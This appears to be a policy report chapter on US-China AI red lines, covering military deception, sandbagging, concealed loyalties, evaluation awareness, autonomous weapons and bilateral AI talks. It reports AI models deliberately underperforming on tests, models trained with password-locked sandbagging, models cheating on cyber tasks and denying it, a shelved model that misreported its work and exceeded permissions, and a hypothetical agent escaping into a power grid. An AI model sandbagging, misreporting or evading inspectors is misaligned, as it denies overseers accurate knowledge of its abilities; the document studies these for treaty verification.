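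The IDAIS wording is hard to apply to military deception because it forbids the *ability* to mislead overseers consistently, and a system good at guessing what an enemy commander believes has much of what it would need to fool an engineer. But the engineer can examine the system's internal workings, retrain it and run it thousands of times, while the commander sees only what it does. The system crosses the line only if it can consistently mislead engineers despite those checks. A government could therefore have a system that deceives enemies and still comply, as long as its engineers' tools stayed good enough to catch the system's attempts to deceive them.

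### When the regulator is foreign

The argument so far assumes that a model's owner and its overseers are on the same side, but under a treaty they might not be. If foreign inspectors were about to test a government's best model, and it was close to a cyber trigger, the government would like it to do badly in the test and well afterwards. The government's own engineers would know the model's real abilities, and only the inspectors would be deceived. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust fully only during emissions tests.

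Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether testers could detect it. The researchers, from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams, one to prepare five models and the other to test them. The first team trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers.

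The testing team had 160 hours of work to find the two underperformers. They read transcripts, varied the prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They judged one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly.

Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored every underperforming model to its full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so the testers still accused the wrong ones. That confusion matters less for a treaty than it did in the contest, because inspectors need to know what a model can do, not whether anyone was hiding it. If one example lifts an honest model over the trigger, the ability was already easy to draw out.

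But this remedy would be hard for governments to accept. Inspectors who are allowed to retrain a model have almost as much access as if they owned a copy, and Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control explains why governments refuse inspections that reveal so much. Inspectors would also have to supply the example used for retraining. That is easy for a multiple-choice test, but for a cyber test the example might be a working attack, which neither government would want to show the other. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their tests had clear right answers, that both underperforming models came from one base model, and that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance a model has reasoned its way into.

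There is less evidence that models underperform without being prompted to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with old attempts to teach apes language, points out that the paper that coined the term "sandbagging" instructed its model to answer dangerous questions wrongly. In another experiment, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. Those results provide little evidence about whether AI systems have aims of their own. But they should still worry treaty inspectors, because a government that wanted to cheat could instruct its model to underperform.

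A government can therefore fear an AI's ability to deceive in its own laboratory but value the same ability when a foreign inspector is testing the system. How much it values the ability depends on which other capabilities would trigger a halt under the treaty. Governments have the most reason to hide capabilities they want, such as hacking. They would still have some reason to hide the others, because a halt would also deprive them of their next model. Officials who found that a system could copy itself, for example, might prefer to hide this while they tried to fix it. Still, a list of triggers with fewer capabilities that governments want would give them fewer reasons to fool inspectors.

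### Concealed loyalties

A model has a concealed loyalty if it secretly serves the interests of one person or organisation while appearing to work normally for everyone else. An intelligence service might want to plant one in a rival's model, and a leader might want one in his own country's systems so that they would side with him in a dispute with the courts or the army. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that outside testers mostly missed such loyalties, even when they knew whom the model served. Knowing this helped a little, but checking the training data worked better.

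Each government should fear finding a concealed loyalty in its own AI systems, which is a reason to expect agreement. However, an official who orders such a loyalty is at odds with every colleague the system might betray, and those colleagues may never learn that there is an issue to negotiate. Planting a concealed loyalty in a rival's model resembles espionage, which states have never agreed to stop.

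The IDAIS deception line may not cover concealed loyalties. It forbids misleading overseers about whether a system would cross one of the other red lines. The power-seeking line concerns a system that increases "its" power, whereas a system loyal to a politician would be increasing the politician's power. Concealing that loyalty would breach the deception line only if it also involved crossing another red line, such as carrying out a cyberattack for the politician, so negotiators who wanted to ban concealed loyalties in general would have to add a provision.

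*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that a hostile partner in joint safety work could put a backdoor, a hidden means of access, into infrastructure that the two countries develop together. The paper still finds research on verification and shared protocols among the more suitable areas for cooperation. The warning matters for a treaty's testing software, because both sides would have to run it on their most valuable models.

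### How far can anyone measure it?

A model can do worse in tests than in real use only if something distinguishes the two. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for scheming, found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that by March 2026 evaluation awareness had influenced the results of tests of models' behaviour.

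A later OpenAI study found that six models did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the usual fear that a model behaves well because it knows it is being watched. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

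The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that it concerned respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it concerned resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample. But if awareness of being tested can raise or lower a score, an inspector cannot simply subtract a margin for it.

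In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI set out three kinds of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and automated auditors that search for failures. The company expects fixed testing to keep getting harder, because each generation of models is better at noticing invented data or obstacles that look designed to provoke a reaction. Auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user, but an ability that a model never displays leaves no trace for them to find.

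Chinese developers have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. It also describes DeepSeek's V4 Pro writing in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also treats sandbagging as a danger to the tests regulators rely on. This is some evidence that scientists in both countries, at least, share the worry.

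One way to check for deliberate underperformance is to add random noise to the model. According to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse, while one that is hiding it often improves at first, because the noise disrupts the hiding before it damages the skill. Google DeepMind tests whether a model can work out what setting it is in and get round oversight, which are skills that successful deception requires. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully once in use.

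A deceptive model could fail those tests on purpose too, but it needs some skill at deception before it can feign having none, so developers who test early and often should see the skill emerge. This reasoning works for deception that arises by accident in training, but not when a developer has taught the model to fail.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the best-known case of a developer acting on test results about deception. In some internal tests, the model did not accurately report what it had done and tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse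 than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

So a laboratory can measure some deception, and it can lose a product because of the result. But this model misreported its own work to users. Nothing public suggests that it misled OpenAI or a regulator about dangerous abilities, which the IDAIS line forbids. OpenAI also gave no figure for its threshold, and a treaty would need one.

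The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The new model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. OpenAI said it was investigating the omissions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

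On biology, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's tests, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found mixed results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi thinks the most likely explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. The evaluators may instead have measured different skills, or measured the same skills differently. A treaty body with a biological trigger would have had to decide between these explanations before it could say whether the model was approaching that trigger.

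### Why the other triggers need this one

If a model may be sandbagging, its failure in a test of dangerous ability no longer suggests that it is safe in that respect. Passes are not fully trustworthy either, because cheating could make a model look more skilled than it is and set off an unnecessary halt. All five frontier models that AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

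Hiding is worse than an ordinary testing error because it can make every test fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has crossed three red lines, and each line has its own test that catches a crossing 90% of the time. If the tests err independently, all three miss the model once in a thousand cases. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the model underperforms on everything without anyone noticing. The chance that all three miss it rises to just over 20%, and a fourth or fifth test would hardly lower it. A compute threshold would avoid this problem because inspectors would count chips instead of relying on the model's answers.

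Deception is an awkward trigger because the IDAIS line forbids consistent deception, and a consistently successful deceiver would show no sign of it. The burden of proof therefore matters more here than elsewhere. IDAIS puts it on developers, who would have to show that their test results were honest. No developer can do that completely now, so a treaty that halted training whenever the proof fell short would halt it immediately. A milder rule would void doubtful results and forbid the next training run until inspectors had retrained and retested the model.

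If negotiators shortened the list of red lines, they would also have to rewrite the deception entry. It covers only deception about the other red lines, so if they removed cyberattack, a model that hid its hacking skill from inspectors would no longer break any rule. Yet inspectors who caught it doing so could hardly trust its results on biology or self-replication. The entry could instead require honest performance in every test the treaty provides for, but a government that had just won an exemption for its cyber tools would probably accept that only if the treaty provided for no hacking tests.

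## Would either military give up battlefield autonomy?

Battlefield autonomy is the ability of a military system to select and attack targets, or direct operations, without a human decision each time. Inspectors would have more trouble locating it than a model that hacks or deceives, which some laboratory must have trained, because it may be in a drone, a missile, a ship's gun or a computer at headquarters. Armies have used simple forms of it for decades, so negotiators would first have to decide how much of it they wanted to stop.

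### Degrees of autonomy

Weapons differ in how many steps of an attack the machine takes by itself.

| Degree | What the machine does | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Finds its way to an area | Picks the target and steers the attack | A drone that keeps to its route without satellite signals |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a chosen target and hits it | Picks the target | A drone that finishes its attack after a jammer cuts the video link |
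| Target recommendation | Finds and ranks possible targets | Approves each strike | Headquarters software that searches images and intercepted signals |
| Supervised engagement | Selects and attacks targets | Watches, and can stop it | A ship's automatic gun against incoming missiles |
| Full autonomy | Selects and attacks targets once activated | Chooses the area and time | Israel's Harpy, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it |

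The Harpy is not new. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s.

The step from terminal guidance to full autonomy can be small. A drone that can follow a tank its pilot has chosen already has a camera, a processor and software that distinguishes tanks from their surroundings. A software update might let it choose the tank as well. How much the machine decides also depends on how long it searches and where. A Harpy that spends an hour over a known air-defence site makes few choices, but a drone that hunted over a city for days would make many.

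Speed is the oldest reason for wanting autonomy. A missile skimming over the sea may give a ship's crew only seconds to react, so navies let guns fire automatically. Militaries also run short of pilots before drones, so needing one pilot for each drone limits how many they can fly.

The war in Ukraine has made jamming another pressing reason to keep autonomy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jammers cut the link to 70 of every 100 piloted drones before they arrive, leaving 30 that can still attack. If the other 70 can finish the attack alone, and half of them succeed, the number that get through rises from 30 to 65. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

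### What has happened in Ukraine and the Middle East?

Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). That figure includes drones flown remotely by pilots, so it is weak evidence of how much autonomy matters.

Accounts conflict on whether fully autonomous attacks have taken place. An AFP report from November 2026, The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, says Russia has "reportedly used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect". In the same month, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported that experts saw no evidence yet of such weapons in use, although AI-assisted weapons under human control had appeared in Ukraine and Gaza. Activists quoted in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI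 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not widespread. Their presence does not show that any has attacked without a pilot choosing the target.

Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since some people would call a drone autonomous if it finishes an attack alone and others only if it chose the target. Evidence is also hard to get, because wreckage may contain a processor able to pick targets but won't show whether a pilot chose the target.

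The best-documented systems in the Middle East recommend targets and leave the attack to people. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024, citing intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the software largely chose the targets even though people approved the strikes, and a treaty that required only human approval would permit this.

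### Washington's position

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition covers the last two rows of the table. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many new systems before development and again before fielding. Appropriate judgment may mean approving each shot or deciding where to release a swarm.

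The directive is department policy, not law, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by November (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how firmly Washington wanted to keep the option of battlefield autonomy. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks and wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier models were too unreliable to run them, and he offered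 to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department had no wish to develop weapons that operated without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic did not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

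The Pentagon's refusal to accept the exception is weak evidence that it valued the option of using such weapons. If it had no interest in them, it would seem to have lost nothing by accepting, but officials may simply object to a supplier limiting any military use, including one they never intend. A limit agreed with China would raise different objections.

OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The contract language it published bars the use of its systems to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit is no stricter than the policy, and the directive requires only "appropriate" judgment.

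On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, the first new command since Space Command in 2019. A four-star officer will lead it, and its job is to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of advanced weapons and large numbers of cheap autonomous ones (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*), and plans to test the cheap ones in exercises and, where possible, in combat.

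MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that the command isn't expected to exist for another year and that an interim effort, Project Agincourt, will prepare for it. Still, a government that meant to bargain away battlefield autonomy would be unlikely to create a senior command whose budget and careers depend on it.

### Beijing's position

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will shape command, intelligence and weapons much as computer networks did a generation earlier. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Some Chinese military writers go further and anticipate a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human commanders to follow. The American analyst Elsa Kania described their work in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Writers in military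 journals are freer to speculate than military planners, so their articles are better evidence of interest than of policy.

The Chinese leadership also has some reason to fear autonomous weapons, regardless of what Washington builds. The army answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders insist on that control above almost everything else, and a weapon that ignored orders would weaken it. But this fear doesn't extend to a drone swarm that attacks the targets its commander chooses.

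China says it favours a ban, but the weapon it would ban is unusual. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, acts without human intervention through its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China's 2022 paper separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have these features, from "acceptable" ones that people can still control.

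This definition covers only weapons that cannot be stopped and that kill indiscriminately, so it excludes a swarm with a recall button and the Harpy, which attacks only radars. Few commanders would want a weapon that meets the definition, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The definition easily passes the mutual-fear test because it excludes nearly every weapon that armies want.

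### What the UN talks produced

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly does. In 2023 the committee approved the first resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. United Nations records list China among the abstainers, and the United States voted in favour, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In 2024 the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. China abstained again in the full Assembly, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) does not list the United States among the opponents or abstainers.

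Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a 2025 resolution. It asked states to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The resolution of 29 October 2026 went further and called for negotiations on rules, yet it won more votes, 163. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was one of nine states that abstained.

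China has consistently abstained, while the American vote has changed, but neither record shows what the two armies want. A government may oppose a negotiation because it dislikes the forum, and American officials have long argued that the existing laws of war are enough and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations sees calculated ambiguity in China's position. She notes in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that Beijing says it will support a binding instrument once conditions "have matured", but Beijing has not said what those conditions are.

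Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the protocol on blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons in September 2026. The agreement gave campaigners some hope for the convention's review conference in November, which is held only once every five years.

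Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported it. Excélsior had reported that Russia was trying to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The Red Cross wanted negotiations on binding rules to finish within a year. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and restricting the rest. The United States had proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

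Early on 21 November, delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had set no clear mandate to negotiate one. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

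The arithmetic from the Cold War discussion helps explain the resistance. V, the value of a state's own use, is high for battlefield autonomy, and combat in Ukraine keeps raising it. The chance p that a rival complies is low, because a software update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. Part of A, the harm from accidents and third parties, would also remain after a deal between Washington and Beijing, because the deal would not bind Russia, Ukraine or Israel, all among the leaders in drone warfare.

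### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, the two presidents met in Shenzhen. The 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions was a narrower precedent, and their governments had agreed to a dialogue on AI in September. Most of what outsiders know about the new understanding comes from a television interview on 20 November, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave three inconsistent descriptions of it.

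Bessent first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not "be autonomous for major military actions". SI ("super intelligence") is the Trump administration's term for AI. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

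Suppose a general orders 500 drones to destroy every armoured vehicle they find in a certain valley over the next six hours. The operation satisfies Bessent's last version, because a human launched it. It seems to breach the first version, because the drones choose each vehicle without a human taking part. Whether it satisfies the middle version depends on whether a single strike is a "major" action.

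Nobody has publicly defined "major", "involved" or "autonomous". An officer who glances at a list for a few seconds is involved in some sense. It is also unclear whether "SI" includes the small recognition program on a drone or only large general systems. Trump spoke vaguely of "joint guardrails", and Frudd reports that the White House did not reply to a request for details. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text, and nothing suggests that either will let the other check its compliance.

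The Chinese account is different. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and to keep it "under human control". The quoted words do not mention military decisions, and they report only what Xi said, while Bessent described an agreement between the two men. Human control of AI in general is an older Chinese theme, close to what Chinese leaders have told domestic audiences about loss of control. Beijing may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a military promise.

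On the narrowest reading, the understanding is that no machine should start a major operation by itself. Both governments probably do fear that, since a war that began because two automated systems reacted to each other would serve neither. Neither army would have to give up a weapon to comply, because generals expect to decide when to attack and want autonomy mostly for what happens afterwards. Bessent also separated the agreement from any limit on development, telling the interviewer that it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must stay at the frontier.

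### Would a frontier halt stop autonomous weapons?

Even if both armies were willing to give up autonomous weapons, halting frontier training runs would be a poor way to do it, because the software a drone uses to recognise a tank is a small, specialised model. It has to be small to run on a cheap, low-power processor.

Suppose the model needs ten billion operations to examine one image, which is in the range of compact image-recognition models, and about three times as many per image in training. Training it on a million images, each shown a hundred times, would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A frontier run at 10²⁶ FLOP is some thirty million times larger, and even the lowest audit threshold in earlier treaty proposals, 10²¹ FLOP, is more than three hundred times larger. An army could train hundreds of such models a year in an ordinary data centre while fully observing a halt.

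Battlefield autonomy would also work badly as the trigger. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, auditors examine models above a compute threshold, so they would never see the smaller models that run on drones. If they examined weapons instead, they would find that the Harpy had met the condition in the last century. Negotiators would need a threshold between these extremes, and a halt would still fall on the wrong laboratories.

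This argument covers only half of the capability, because the definition also includes systems that direct operations. Those systems increasingly use general models like the ones frontier training runs produce. Amodei wrote in his February statement that the Pentagon used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations. In March 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, which had Claude built into it, had proposed hundreds of targets for American strikes on Iran and ranked them by importance. People still approved the strikes, but a better model would do more of the finding, ranking and scheduling, leaving less for the people who approve its plans.

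Chinese researchers are also testing AI for military planning. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the team said would take human planners 48 hours. The team had a system to promote, and its claim was about the speed of the assessments, not their quality. Still, the work suggests that planners in both countries see a use for the next general model.

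Hegseth named "superintelligence", along with cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, as a cause of the spread of cheap precision weapons. Frontier models can help engineers write a drone's software even if the drone doesn't run one. A halt would slow that help but not end it, because existing models would remain.

A halt would therefore hold headquarters systems near the level that existing models allow, while drones kept improving. This might favor China, which trails America in frontier models but makes most of the world's small commercial drones, and American negotiators would presumably notice.

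## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI so far?

If the mutual-fear test is right, American and Chinese officials should find it easiest to agree about dangers that neither government has a use for, such as loss of control, and hardest to agree about capabilities that both want. Their talks since 2024 only partly fit that expectation. In the first round, the Americans raised loss of control and made no progress. Two years later, alarm at a model's hacking skill, a capability governments prize, helped restart the talks.

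Officials have reached several agreements, but none of them limits the training of AI systems.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To keep talking | Any joint statement, project or rule |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning and in advice to commanders; all other weapons |
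| Beijing, May 2026 | To start a government dialogue on AI | What the dialogue would cover |
| Washington, September 2026 | A named dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident; any means of checking |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and, on the American account, human involvement in major military action | Any published detail |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi cleared the way for talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva the following May. The Los Angeles Times reported, after speaking to four attendees, that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper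 that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal involving restrictions as "a trap".

The choice of delegates may also have mattered. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, and the science ministry and internet regulator supported it. On this reading, Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

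Beijing may still have worried about loss of control. Sullivan thought Chinese leaders did not expect general AI soon, so extreme risks seemed to them remote from the way AI was spreading through their own economy. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested and thinks it fell behind because it lacked computing power. Either way, if Beijing expects an American company to build the first uncontrollable system, it may conclude that the United States should bear the burden of preventing it. The two governments could then disagree about who has to stop work even if they fear the same accident.

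After Sullivan held talks with China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in August 2024, Beijing signalled that there would be a second intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). The dialogue did not take place under Biden, but the two governments did produce the statement on nuclear weapons at a summit in Lima that November. MacCarthy and Schonander think the governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

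The statement clearly passes the mutual-fear test, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on his behalf. Chris McGuire, who ran policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that it sets a precedent. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls nuclear decisions "likely a class of one" and sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

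### Why the talks restarted

Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over the model had prompted quiet discussions before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

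The alarm probably changed more minds in Washington than in Beijing. McGuire writes that the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. The aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked at Davos in January for official talks to resume, and that Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed the IDAIS red lines, called in Munich in February for cooperation on catastrophic risks. Both spoke before anyone outside Anthropic's circle knew about Mythos.

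The two governments may also have been worried about different things. By July about 150 organisations in 15 countries had access to Mythos, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request to use it. Remler says the model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Both governments could worry that criminals would soon have such a model, but Beijing also had to worry that America already had one. The think tank may have wanted access only to find and fix flaws, but its request is hard to reconcile with wanting nobody to have the capability.

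Four days after Trump left Beijing, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's report of the announcement, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no topics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told CNBC that the aim was a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to put them on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

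### The incident channel

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for about 12 hours, which China's commerce ministry later counted as the first dialogue. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the next step was to define protocols for critical threats, naming uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

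US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said chip export controls were not on the agenda for this round of AI talks, The Business Times reports in *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. But looser controls were among Xi's main requests when he came to Washington that week.

After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Unlike the later understanding in Shenzhen, this agreement has matching public texts. But neither government said which incidents would call for a message or what the message would have to contain, as Berkowitz (2026) immediately pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"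 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, have suggested which AI incidents the two governments might tell each other about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely case is an autonomous agent that gets into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says both leaders should quickly learn of any incident involving nuclear command. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be before they share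 it.

Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company escapes and breaks into a Chinese electricity network. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American computers and may take it for preparation for war. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunction for an attack. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened and tell the engineers which connections to cut.

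But a government that had ordered a real intrusion could make the same call, so any caller would need evidence to support its explanation, and that evidence might reveal what the model can do and how it got in. An intelligence service would not report its own operation. The channel therefore helps with the accidents that cyber capability makes possible but does not restrict deliberate use, which is presumably one reason both governments could accept it.

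The precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to War on the Rocks (2026), American leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in 2016 to warn President Putin about cyber interference in the American election. Such arrangements are also easy to leave. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

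### Shenzhen

Before flying to China in November, Bessent said the aims for the next round were to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a direct line for serious incidents. The direct line was still an aim two months after the governments had agreed to it. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* also quotes him as saying that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

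The main reported result, an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump told reporters on his return that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

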